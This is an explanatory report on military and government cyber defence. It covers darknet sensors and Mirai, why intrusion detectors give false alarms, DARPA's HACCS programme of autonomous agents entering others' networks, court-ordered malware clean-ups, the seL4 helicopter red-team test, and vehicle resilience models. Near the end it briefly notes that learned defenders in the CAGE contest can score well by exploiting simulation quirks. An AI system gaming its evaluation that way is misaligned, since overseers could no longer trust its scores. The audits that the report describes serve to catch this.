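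Unused addresses are especially informative because nobody has a good reason to contact them. In 2021 the Pentagon held about 175 million unused addresses, out of about 4.3 billion in IPv4, the older internet addressing system. A device that tried addresses at random would reach one of these about once in every 25 attempts.

That year the Pentagon had a little-known company, Global Resource Systems, announce those addresses to the rest of the internet, which draws in any traffic sent to them. An official statement in TechRadar's *The Pentagon handed over 175m IP addresses to a company* described a pilot to "assess, evaluate and prevent unauthorized use" of the addresses, which might also identify vulnerabilities. OPB's *The big Pentagon internet mystery now partially solved* (2021) used business records to link the company to Packet Forensics, a surveillance equipment maker that also worked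 for DARPA. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the pilot's results.

This method will become less useful as devices move to the newer system, IPv6, which has about 340 trillion trillion trillion addresses. Random searches would almost never find a device, so attackers have to work from lists of addresses, and few of their messages will reach unused blocks.

### Mirai

The Board finished its study in June 2016. On 1 August, Mirai began to spread. It was a botnet, a group of devices that someone controls remotely without their owners' permission. Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers, mainly by trying factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. The following year, Manos Antonakakis and colleagues reconstructed its growth and estimated that it peaked at about 600,000 devices. Much of their evidence came from a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses.

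On 21 October, devices infected with Mirai flooded Dyn, a company that answered name lookups for many large websites. For parts of the day, many people could not reach sites such as Twitter and Netflix. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017), a DARPA briefing for companies, states on one slide that Mirai "shut down east coast internet". This is an exaggeration, because the service that turned the sites' names into addresses had failed, but the sites themselves and most connections still worked.

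Mirai's searches reached the unused addresses about seven weeks before its first very large attack, so the signals the Board named could have given early warning. But sensors on the Pentagon's own unused addresses would probably have picked up little of this traffic, because Mirai's code skipped blocks of addresses belonging to the Department of Defense.

The Board argued that attacks of this scale and speed would overwhelm any defence with a human in the loop. Mirai's early growth partly supports this. The botnet at first doubled in size about every 75 minutes, so an analyst who took five hours to confirm the outbreak would have faced 16 times as many infected devices. But the worst attacks came weeks later, which left people time to choose a response. Mirai therefore supports the case for automatic detection more than the case for automatic retaliation or repair.

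### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection compares traffic with patterns from known attacks. The Mirai malware had an unusually clear signature. Each message it sent in search of victims contained a number that ordinary software picks more or less at random, but Mirai set it equal to the address it was contacting. A harmless message would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion times, so a detector looking for this pattern would raise almost no false alarms.

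Signatures are weak because an attacker can change them, in this case by editing a line of code. Mirai's author published the source code in autumn 2016, and others soon made their own versions. *Tracking the IoT botnets bloodline* describes this as a general pattern, in which releasing a botnet's code leads to innumerable variants.

Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. It suits simple devices fairly well, because a thermostat that contacts one server every five minutes is much more predictable than a person with a laptop. But unusual behaviour often has a harmless cause. If a manufacturer sends out a software update, or a city's power returns after a cut, thousands of devices will behave strangely at once, much as they would in a coordinated attack.

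Many recent detectors use machine learning to combine the two approaches. Engineers give a program labelled examples of normal and malicious traffic, and it learns to tell them apart. It can then recognise attacks that resemble its examples without matching them exactly.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alerts when intrusions are rare. Suppose that 100 devices in a network of 1,000,000 are compromised, and that a detector catches 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the healthy devices. It will flag 99 compromised devices and about 1,000 healthy ones, so only about 9 percent of its alerts will be real.

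In general, if b is the share of devices that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would add one true alert in this example. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 100 false alerts, so about half of all alerts would be real. The false-alarm rate matters more because it applies to nearly a million devices, while the detection rate applies to 100.

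Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector in the example classifies 99.9 percent of devices correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.99 percent. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each alert, the 1,099 alerts would take 23 people eight hours, and more than 20 of them would spend that time checking healthy devices.

A second test helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alerts and only about one of the false ones. But two programs that examine the same traffic tend to make the same mistakes.

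The Board's focus on large intrusions avoids part of the problem. If the detector checks every device once an hour and false alarms are independent, their hourly number will typically vary from the average of 1,000 by about 32, the square root of 1,000. An extra 99 alerts would stand out, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in 1,000 hours, or every six weeks. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the extra 990 alerts would clearly show that an attack was under way, but about half of the flagged devices would still be healthy. An aggregate alarm can therefore justify an investigation or a warning to internet providers, but not action against any particular device.

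### Detectors on unfamiliar networks

Published intrusion detectors often score above 99 percent, but usually in tests on traffic from the network they were trained on. They do much worse on traffic from other networks.

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested three standard methods on two public datasets of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and TON IoT. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it was 95.08 percent accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79 percent accurate on TON IoT. When trained on one and tested on the other, its accuracy fell below 40 percent. If the task was to separate attacks from normal traffic, random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Both datasets come from the University of New South Wales, so moving to a different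 network in practice could be a bigger change than the one tested.

*BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) used a stricter measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of attacks found and has a maximum of 1. Its botnet detector scored 0.83 when its training covered all five collections of traffic in the test, but averaged 0.56 when tested on a collection left out of its training. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.56 would mean that the detector missed 44 percent of attacks and that 44 percent of its alerts were false.

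The lower score, 0.56, is somewhat unfair because the part of the detector that stores information about each collection kept its random starting values for the held-out collection. The researchers therefore treat the score as a lower bound. They still conclude that anyone installing the detector on a new network would have to adjust it with local traffic or redesign it.

Intrusion detectors for industrial devices show a similar pattern. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), Bilal and colleagues found that F1 scores, averaged across types of traffic, fell by up to 30 percentage points when a model trained on one industrial collection was tested on another. Verkerken and colleagues found a substantial drop for models that learn without labelled attacks, so anomaly detection has the same problem. Testing across several networks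 can also help, because it exposes weaknesses that testing on a single collection misses and can extend what a detector recognises without labelling more data.

These scores may overstate how well the detectors work, even on familiar networks, because research datasets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. The detector in the example catches 99 percent of compromised devices, but its F1 score is only 0.17 because such devices are so rare.

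Adjusting a detector to local traffic requires a clean sample of that traffic. If intruders are already inside the network, the detector may learn to treat their activity as normal. Armed forces face this problem more often than most users, because each deployment creates a new network in an unfamiliar place.

### Sensors on the battlefield

In 2017 the US Army Research Laboratory gave an initial $25 million to an alliance of universities led by the University of Illinois to study the "Internet of Battlefield Things". The term covers networks that link ground sensors, drones, vehicles and soldiers' equipment. These networks might also use nearby civilian devices, such as traffic cameras, whose owners may be neutral or hostile.

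The Board's outside monitoring suits these networks poorly. Units move, turn their radios off to avoid detection and lose equipment, so normal traffic changes constantly. Alexander Kott, an Army scientist, argued in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018) that having local sensors report to distant analysts, the usual arrangement, is often infeasible because battlefield communications are too limited. He wanted each vehicle or other platform to carry a software agent that would usually have to work alone.

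*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), by a NATO group that Kott chaired, describes a software agent that would defend against enemy malware. The agent would plan and carry out several steps, anticipate their side effects and act where people might be unable to intervene. It was a concept, with no results from combat or trials, and the group called for more research.

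DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) describes a programme to detect intrusions from changes in a device's radio emissions, sound, heat and power use. A processor running unfamiliar code may draw power in a different pattern, which malware cannot easily hide. The method requires no access to the device's software, but the sensor has to be close enough to pick up a faint signal. One aim of the programme was to increase this distance. Its budget for fiscal 2018 to 2020 came to $44 million.

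Any of these methods can miss false data. An enemy who takes over a sensor can make it report whatever they like. An enemy can also deceive a sensor without tampering with it, for example by parking heated dummy vehicles in front of an infrared camera. The camera still works correctly and its traffic looks normal, so an intrusion detector has nothing to find.

Comparing readings from several sensors offers some protection. Suppose ten sensors along a road each count ten vehicles, and an enemy makes one report 110. The average doubles to 20, but the median, the middle value, stays at ten. The enemy would have to control five of the sensors to change the median. If all ten are the same model with the same flaw, taking over five may be little harder than taking over one.

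A commander who believes false data might send supply trucks down a road that only appears empty, or order a strike on vehicles that do not exist. The staff who put the school in Minab on a target list made a similar mistake with old data, although no enemy had planted it. A commander who discovers the deception may also stop trusting sensors that work. An enemy could trigger false intrusion alerts so that software or staff disconnect working sensors, cutting off data the unit needs.

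### From detecting to acting

The number of false alerts defenders can tolerate depends on how they respond. Warning all 1,099 owners in the earlier example would do little harm. Blocking their devices for an hour would annoy about 1,000 innocent people, but an internet provider could lift the block. Changing the devices' software would put 1,000 healthy machines at risk, perhaps including medical monitors and factory controls.

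DARPA's Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS) aimed at this last kind of response. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), argued that protecting the Pentagon's own networks was not enough, because most infected devices were in neutral networks. The software would have four tasks:

1. Find infected networks and work out which devices and software they contain.
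2. Enter them through publicly known flaws that the owners have not repaired.
3. Send a software agent through the network to the infected device, or to a neighbouring device that can block its traffic.
4. Neutralise the malware and shut the agent down.

The software had to work even if owners did not know about the infection and took no part. Defense One (2018) described the aim as disabling malware without owners ever knowing, though Keromytis, who managed the programme for DARPA, told companies that stealth was not a primary concern.

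Keromytis listed Welchia, a worm released in 2003, among the precedents he considered unreliable and unsafe. Welchia spread by itself, removed another worm and tried to repair the flaw that had let it in. Its traffic clogged many networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps.

DARPA therefore set demanding targets over three 16-month phases. Contractors had to increase the share of the world's internet addresses they characterised from 5 to 80 percent, and their accuracy in identifying botnets and networks from 80 to 95 percent. By the end, they would have to verify 95 percent of the agents' code and all the rules governing the agents' operation. Verification here means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof is valuable, but the specification may still not account for every device an agent encounters, such as an old printer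 or a hospital pump.

A target of 95 percent accuracy also runs into the base-rate problem. Suppose that 1 percent of 1,000,000 networks are infected and the software is right about 95 percent of both the infected and the healthy ones. It will flag 9,500 infected networks and 49,500 healthy ones. DARPA wanted an agent to stop if it found no botnet, which would limit the damage. But the agent would already have broken into the network by then, and about five in six of the networks it entered would have been healthy.

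HACCS ended without a public account of how well it worked. DARPA's acting director told reporters in July 2020 that the programme was making strides, according to Janes (2020), but its report gives no measurements. DARPA's official programme page, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, marks HACCS as complete and lists no results. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the software on real networks.

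DARPA also declined to disclose the budget, although some contract awards are public. ExecutiveBiz reported awards of $8.7 million to Systems & Technology Research and $7.5 million to Arizona State University. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* reported a $7.9 million award to Kudu. Packet Forensics received $1.2 million in 2018 and later a $10 million order, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*. These awards total about $35 million, less than half of the $80 million the Board had suggested for detection alone.

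Defenders can also reduce the damage without entering anyone else's device. Another DARPA programme, Extreme Distributed Denial of Service Defense, tried to protect the targets of botnets by spreading services across many machines, moving them and misleading the attacker. This approach leaves the devices infected, but a mistake affects only the defender's own network.

### Clean-ups under a court order

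American police and prosecutors have removed malware from other people's devices for years, with a judge's permission. Since December 2016 a federal rule has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. It also requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant. Three operations announced by the Justice Department show how the limits work:

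| Announced | Target | What the court allowed | How owners learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Coreflood, on personal and business computers | Sending a command that stopped the malware, without reading files | Through internet providers, with a chance to opt out |
| 2024 | KV, on hundreds of home and office routers | Deleting the malware and blocking its return | From the FBI or through internet providers |
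| 2025 | PlugX, on about 4,250 US computers | Sending the malware's own command to delete itself | Through internet providers |

In the Coreflood case, the court order came from a civil lawsuit, and the FBI asked for owners' written consent before removing the malware completely. Later operations removed malware first and told owners afterwards, which is faster but means that an owner who finds out a month later can no longer refuse.

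The FBI tested its commands on the relevant types of router before the KV operation. It warned that restarting a router would undo the protection. A temporary change leaves the owner with a vulnerable device, but it limits the damage if the change causes a fault.

A judge's approval does not guarantee that the software is safe. The judge usually hears only from the government and has to rely on its description of the tests. But the process forces officials to describe, before they act, the devices, the permitted changes and the time allowed, and it makes them answer to someone outside their agency. In HACCS, DARPA left legal authority to whichever agencies would eventually use the software. Keromytis told companies that doctrine and the legal framework were "outside the technical scope of the effort".

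A US warrant also does not give the FBI authority over devices abroad, such as a router in Brazil, and Keromytis noted that most botnet devices are outside US jurisdiction. International cooperation can partly make up for this. In the PlugX case, French authorities led a wider operation and the FBI dealt with computers in the United States.

This process still allows for automation. *Hitchhiking Vaccine* presents ECHO, a tool that finds how a piece of malware receives updates and prepares an update that disables or removes it. The researchers intend it for use "after obtaining legal permission". They point out that police takedowns take months to prepare and often leave devices infected, so attackers can regain control.

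Georgia Tech reports that ECHO is 75 percent effective, meaning that it found a way to deal with 523 of 702 Android malware samples. The figure does not measure the share of a botnet's devices that ECHO would clean. Software does the slow technical analysis and a court decides whether anyone may use the result, which is a sensible division of labour.

### Who decides, who pays and what record remains

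The Board's proposal delegates only the decision to raise an alarm. HACCS would have delegated much more by letting an agent choose a path through a stranger's network and judge which device was infected, within rules that programmers had written in advance. In a court-authorised clean-up, officials choose which malware to target and what action to take, and a judge approves both before any command goes out.

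The limits on HACCS agents were to include which devices they could enter and how long they could remain. DARPA wanted software to identify critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but left whether to act there to the rules of operation. A warrant sets comparable limits in language the public can read, though it is often sealed until the operation is over.

If a botnet clean-up sends commands from a central server, people can stop it by switching off the server, which protects every device that has not yet received a command. An agent already inside a network is harder to recall. DARPA's plans relied on the agent stopping itself under certain conditions, such as finding no botnet. The device's owner could unplug it, but only if they knew the agent was there.

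If a defender's software disables a third party's device, the device's owner will probably pay for the loss. US law allows some negligence claims against the federal government, but the exceptions are broad, and one excludes claims that arise abroad. A foreign owner might have to ask their own government to raise the matter with the US government. Few people would sue over a $100 router. Private companies have even less reason to attempt a clean-up, which Keromytis described as risky and illegal for them.

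A compensation fund for ordinary devices would be cheap. If an operation reached 200,000 devices and broke one in a thousand, replacing those 200 at $100 each would cost $20,000. If one of them controlled a ventilator, the harm would matter much more than the money, which is a good reason to exclude such devices from the start.

To make a claim, an owner also has to know what happened. A router that stops working looks the same whether age, malware or a government repair caused the failure. Removing malware can destroy evidence, so investigators need a copy of the malware, the exact command sent, the time, and the device's condition before and after. Court-authorised operations leave at least a warrant and a notice to the owner. DARPA's public plans for HACCS set targets for accuracy and verified code, but none for notifying the people whose networks its agents would enter.

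## Vehicles that check and repair themselves after a cyberattack

A military vehicle under cyberattack may have only seconds to respond and nobody to consult, whereas officials cleaning up a botnet can prepare for months and consult a judge before they send a command. The best network defences combine data from sensors around the world and analyse them on powerful computers, so they "exploit network resources to protect networks", as the Defense Science Board put it in 2016. A truck keeping radio silence or a drone flying through jamming cannot use these defences.

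Such a vehicle may also have no crew to take over from a failed computer. Some high-performance aircraft cannot stay stable without software, even with a crew. The Board cited the malware that infected the cockpits of Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in 2011. Staff on the ground had great difficulty removing it.

Traditional cyber defence aims to resist an attack. The Board wanted these vehicles to concentrate on cyber resilience, the ability to keep performing a mission during an attack and to recover afterwards. A resilient vehicle doesn't need to understand the attack or defeat it completely. Its software has four jobs:

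1. Detect the attack, for instance by checking that the vehicle's programs are still the approved ones.
2. Work out which subsystems the attacker has corrupted, and how much each matters to the current mission.
3. Restore the essential subsystems from known good copies.
4. Isolate the others or shut them down.

The answer to the second job depends on what the vehicle is being used for. Brakes are essential to both a scouting vehicle and a supply truck following a marked road, but a camera is essential only to the scouting vehicle.

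The Board proposed annual contests that would start with an obvious attempt to disable a vehicle, then move on to stealthier attempts to misuse its functions, and then to several attackers at once. DARPA does not appear to have held them. Researchers have instead worked on parts of the problem separately.

### What official tests found

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's own tests. Between 2012 and 2017, testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems in development that they examined. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

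Two of the auditors' examples show how hard it is to detect an attack. Testers caused one system to restart, but its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed by itself. On another, the intrusion detector correctly identified the testers' activity, but it gave warnings so often that operators had begun to ignore them.

These tests covered weapons in development, not those already in service, and some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. But older equipment is unlikely to be safer. DVIDS's *GVSC Cyber Cyclone demonstrates ground vehicle cyber resiliency*, an Army account, reports that the technologies on existing Army ground vehicles are not resilient because their designers did not have current threats in mind.

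The Army has tried to protect one such vehicle, the M1A2 tank, with a device called Bus Defender. A data bus is the shared cable that carries messages between a vehicle's computers. TWZ's *Army Tests System That Prevents M1 Abrams Tank From Being Hacked* reports the Army's claim that the device stopped simulated attacks while the tank kept working fully. The Army centre that developed the device also ran the attacks and did not disclose what they were. The test shows that the device can work on a real tank, but it does not show how well the device would hold up against an attacker who had studied it.

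In a study of how to defeat autonomous systems, the Defense Science Board (2020) recommended that the Pentagon set and enforce resilience guidelines for systems that use AI, and that testing continue after a system enters service. It reasoned that each use of autonomy gives an enemy something new to attack.

### How integrity validation works

Integrity validation checks that a system's software and settings are still the ones its owner approved. The usual method uses a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the hash. The owner calculates the hash of every approved file and stores the hashes where an attacker cannot alter them. The vehicle later recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

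The comparison is only as reliable as the computer that performs it. Malware that controls this computer can make it pass the check by reporting the approved hash whatever the file contains, or by giving the checking program a clean copy to examine while running a different one.

Engineers can avoid this by starting from a small piece of hardware or permanent code that an attacker cannot rewrite. When the vehicle starts, this component checks the first program before running it, that program checks the next, and so on. The sequence shows that the vehicle started with approved software, but an attacker might still change a program during the mission. A separate computer has to keep reading the running system's memory to detect such a change.

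Some attacks pass even a perfect check. If approved software contains a flaw, its hash will match until an attacker uses the flaw to change the software. False satellite signals can send a truck the wrong way without altering any of its software. Hashes do not work for data that changes constantly, such as speed and position, so engineers have to write rules for it instead. A rule might reject a speed reading that jumps from 20 to 90 kilometres per hour in a second, but an attacker could get past it by raising the reading one kilometre per hour at a time.

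False alarms matter too, because a vehicle repeats its checks so often. Checking 50 components once a second during an eight-hour mission takes 1.44 million checks. Even if one check in a million gave a false alarm, the vehicle would interrupt a healthy component once or twice per mission.

### The sidecar

The Board suggested putting the checking program and the known good copies in a "sidecar", a separate trusted module that engineers could attach to many kinds of vehicle. The sidecar would examine the other computers from outside, without relying on their reports, and reload their software when necessary. Staff could update it between missions.

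Reloading a program also restores the flaw that let the attacker in. An attacker who has automated the attack could repeat it at once, and the vehicle might spend the rest of the mission restarting. The Board therefore suggested storing slightly different versions of each program, so an attack that worked on one might fail on the next.

A module that can replace the software in every subsystem is also the most valuable target on the vehicle, so its designers have to keep it simple and limit what the other computers can send it. Ordinary maintenance is another danger, because if a technician installs new braking software and forgets to update the sidecar, the sidecar will treat the new version as an attack and restore the old one.

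### HACMS and the Little Bird

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), already under way when the Board wrote, dealt with the last of the Board's four jobs, isolating what an attacker has corrupted. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that, for the work on aircraft, researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that took part, reports in *Starting 2017 off strong* that the programme had four hardware platforms in all.

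In 2013 DARPA hired a red team of professional testers to attack the original helicopter. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a detailed account of the project, they gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. One computer flew the aircraft, while a second, the mission computer, communicated with the ground and used a camera to navigate. The mission software was a single large application, so a flaw in any part could expose the rest.

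The new design was built on the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use the memory and hardware. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a mistake in a camera driver may give an attacker control of the whole system. seL4 has about 10,000 lines and does little beyond sharing out memory and processor time and passing permitted messages. It can serve as a separation kernel, which mainly keeps programs apart, though its designers made it more general.

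Under seL4, a program can use only the resources it holds a "capability" for, a kind of permit that programs cannot forge. For example, the camera software might be allowed to send messages to the mission-management program, but not to write to that program's memory or contact the flight computer.

Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, in four steps:

1. They put the old mission software in a virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer, and ran it on seL4. This added no security by itself.
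2. They divided the software among several virtual machines, connected by as few channels as possible.
3. They replaced the parts that handled communications, encryption and mission management with new programs, written in a language that rules out many common errors. They left the camera software on Linux, where they expected it to have flaws.
4. They assessed the security of the whole from the strength of each part and the barriers between them.

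In February 2017 the helicopter flew around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while the red team attacked it. One attack came from the camera software and another from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The red team had all the code and documents and could see all external communications. The engineers had also given the team full control of the camera's virtual machine, as though an earlier attack had succeeded. The helicopter flew its course, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

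DARPA (2025) later wrote that two test pilots had been on board, that the red team "failed" and that nobody has hacked the system since. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports more precisely that the attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight, which shows that the barriers held.

In 2021 DARPA let visitors at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, attack the quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021), of the team behind seL4, announced that the kernel had defeated them "comprehensively". The result is encouraging, but people at a conference have much less time to find a flaw than a foreign intelligence service does.

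### What the proof covers

Testing a program means running it on examples. A program with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion possible input combinations, and trying a billion each second would take 585 years. A proof can cover them all, just as a mathematician can show that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding every pair. For seL4, researchers wrote a mathematical description of what the kernel should do and proved that its code always does this. A computer checked each step of the proof.

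They also proved that no program can gain more access than the system's policy allows, or change data that the policy protects. With a stricter configuration, no program can obtain another's data without permission. These results hold even if an attacker controls one of the programs, so they suited a helicopter with a camera under an attacker's control.

The guarantees stop at several points:

- Hardware: the proof assumes that the processor works as its makers describe.
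- Timing: a program might infer a secret from how long another takes to do something.
- Jamming and encryption: the security argument leaves out radio jamming and assumes that nobody can guess the encryption key.
- Other software: most programs on the helicopter had no proof of correctness, and the proof for the program that sets up the system at the start covered a precise model of it, not the actual code.
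- The whole aircraft: engineers argued informally from the proofs to the security of the complete system.

The design also assumes that a properly authenticated order from the ground is legitimate, so if an attacker took over the ground station and sent such orders, the kernel would deliver them as designed. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens vehicles protected by only the HACMS approach or only run-time monitoring, the method behind run-time assurance in uncrewed fighters.

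HACMS was also not designed to repair anything, and the red team still controlled the camera software at the end of the attack. This would hardly have mattered if the helicopter had been delivering supplies, but on a mission to photograph a road, it would have returned safely with pictures that nobody could trust.

### Making proofs part of ordinary engineering

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that engineers can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. If so, the obstacle is expertise rather than money. DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, tried to build more of that expertise into tools. Cofer (2022) describes software that changes a design to counter a threat, generates secure components from a specification, and builds the final system from a model that engineers have verified.

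A later programme, PROVERS, is aimed at ordinary software developers at defence companies. According to Collins Aerospace (2024), its goals include tools that fit into developers' normal routine and can handle software that changes in small steps. Handling these changes is important for military drones, whose software may need an update every few weeks, because a proof applies to only one version of a program. A method that required experts to start again after each update would be impractical. PROVERS also includes red-team attacks to test whether the resulting software is more secure.

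In July 2024 Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army, flew in an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter and afterwards asked how to stop an enemy from hacking such aircraft. DARPA's director told her about HACMS, according to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*. The conversation took place more than seven years after the Little Bird's flight, which suggests that the method was not yet routine in Army aviation.

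### Measuring a truck's recovery

A proof can show that a barrier will hold, but not how much of a mission a vehicle will complete after losing a subsystem. The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to measure this. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove, 2023) considers a malware-infected truck that cannot get outside help, either because it must keep radio silence or because the malware blocks its communications. The paper defines "bonware" as everything on the truck that resists the malware or repairs the damage, including physical features such as a cooling system that is slow to overheat.

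They define functionality, F, as the rate at which the truck accomplishes its mission. If the mission is to cover a distance, F is the truck's speed. In the simplest version of the model, F changes as follows:

dF/dt = B(F₀ − F) − M·F

F₀ is normal functionality, M is the strength of the attack and B is the strength of the defence. The attack removes a share of the functionality that remains, while the defence restores a share of what is missing. When the two balance, functionality settles at

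F = F₀ × B / (B + M)

With B = 0.3 and M = 0.1, this is 75 percent of normal. At that level the defence restores 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 percentage points per unit of time, and the attack removes 0.1 × 75 = 7.5. (A misprint in one of the published equations would make the loss a fifth instead of a quarter, but the accompanying text is correct.)

The same equation describes a subsystem that is either working or broken. If the attacker disables it after an average of 10 minutes and the defence repairs it in an average of 3 minutes 20 seconds, the subsystem works 75 percent of the time. Keeping functionality at 95 percent while an attack continues requires B to be 19 times as large as M, compared with 3 times for 75 percent.

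Ellis, Parker and colleagues built a test bed for the model in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023). They connected real vehicle control units from a Toyota security kit to a simulated six-wheeled military vehicle. An automated driver steered the vehicle around a virtual course of about 151 kilometres that included main roads, hills and rough ground. Messages passed between the real units and the simulation, so tampering with the units would change how the simulated vehicle drove.

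The published experiment used simulated malware that kept the engine's cooling fan running. The fan needs about 50 horsepower, which cuts the power available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. The defence monitored the engine's temperature and waited to rule out a brief anomaly. It then reloaded the fan controller's software, which took the controller out of action for 20 seconds. Each run lasted 800 seconds, and Ellis and colleagues measured functionality by fuel efficiency.

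| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack began | 283 seconds | 619 seconds |
| Effect appeared | About 307 seconds | About 669 seconds |
| Recovery began (estimate) | 408 seconds | 774 seconds |
| Fuel efficiency lost while the effect lasted | 10.76% | 11.42% |
| Strength of the attack, M (per second) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Strength of the defence, B (per second) | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The estimates of M and B hardly changed when the attack came at a different point on the route. Engineers need this stability because otherwise they could not tell whether a vehicle did better because of its defences or because the road was easier. But two runs with one attack are only a small test of whether the estimates are stable.

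The fitted version of the model assumes that the attack's effect ends when the defence takes over, so the truck's functionality rises back towards normal. In this experiment, functionality did not settle at B / (B + M). The 75 percent figure in the earlier example is for an attacker who keeps attacking, which the experiment did not include.

The fitted values also show that roughly three quarters of the lost functionality came during the 100 seconds or so before recovery began, so faster detection would have helped more than faster repair. But part of that delay was deliberate, and a defence that reacted at once might reload the controller whenever the truck climbed a steep hill.

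A fan controller is also easy to repair while the truck is moving. At 60 kilometres per hour, the truck travels about 330 metres in the 20 seconds the controller is out of action. If the same repair disabled the steering, the vehicle would need a second steering computer or have to stop first.

Both the truck and the malware were simulated, and the defence was prepared for this particular attack. Ellis and colleagues planned to repeat the work with an actual vehicle, and report that experts found the data similar to what real systems would produce. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023), a later paper from the project, describes further experiments with a truck on a test bed.

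A commander can miss the most important information if resilience is reduced to a single score. A truck that runs at 90 percent of its normal speed throughout a mission has the same average as one that runs normally but stops completely for a tenth of the mission, yet only the second becomes a stationary target. Kott and colleagues recognise this weakness of averages, so they estimate M and B separately.

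Combining the scores for several functions can also hide the failure of one of them. Ellis and colleagues square each function's score before combining them, which favours the functions that still work. Under their formula, a truck with a perfect engine and no brakes would score 71 percent if the two counted equally, even though it would be unsafe to drive. An ordinary average would give 50 percent.

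### Defending a drone network without a clean copy

The truck could reload a clean copy of its software. In CAGE Challenge 3, a public contest run in simulation, no clean copy exists because an attacker hid malware in the drones at the factory. The eighteen drones must still relay messages for people on the ground. When the malware activates on a drone, it takes control and may then spread, block traffic, flood the network or intercept messages.

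The contest is part of a series meant to encourage the development of software that defends networks without human help. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges involved one defender protecting a small company's network, while the third required several working together. Each drone carried its own defender, which could observe only part of the network and send its neighbours 16 bits at a time.

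*Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) compared defenders that followed hand-written rules with defenders trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A perfect score was zero, and a network in which every message failed throughout a run scored −9,000. The scores below are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Defence | Average score | Share of the maximum penalty |
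|---|---|---|
| No malware, for comparison | −355 | 4% |
| 7 rule-based and 11 learned defenders | −1,488 | 17% |
| Hand-written rules only | −1,578 | 18% |
| Learned defenders only, best result | −6,745 | 75% |
| Best of the simple strategies supplied with the contest | −7,397 | 82% |
| No defence | −8,292 | 92% |

Under the hand-written rules, each healthy drone broadcast its number at every step. If a neighbour stopped broadcasting, the others treated it as compromised, warned the rest of the network and tried to retake control of it. Learned defenders had trouble discovering this strategy because the information they received at each step did not include their neighbours' earlier actions. Adding that information improved their score from −7,618 to −6,884, still far below the rules' score.

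Hicks and colleagues found that learned defenders did much better when trained in a team that already followed the rules. Given 1,000 runs, the mixed team's advantage over the rules alone is probably real, but it is only 1 percent of the maximum penalty, so most of the protection came from a strategy that people had worked out.

The roll call succeeded partly because the simulated malware did not fake the drones' broadcasts. When the malware took over a drone, it removed the defender and the broadcasts stopped. Real malware could keep sending the drone's number, and the other drones would continue to trust that drone. A computer that reports its own hash has the same weakness, and Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to turn such protocols against their users.

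These results are from 2023, so they do not show the limits of today's learned defenders. Researchers have since moved on to a fourth challenge, and *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits that contest, its standard defenders and the tables of results based on it. Such audits are useful because a defender can score highly by exploiting quirks of the simulation that real networks would not have.

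### Continuing the mission after a self-check

In the Board's proposal, designers and commanders delegate three decisions to the vehicle's software: what the attacker has corrupted, what the vehicle can do without, and whether the mission should continue. Speed is a good reason to delegate the first two. The third is often less urgent once the vehicle has isolated the damage, because a truck, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop for ten minutes.

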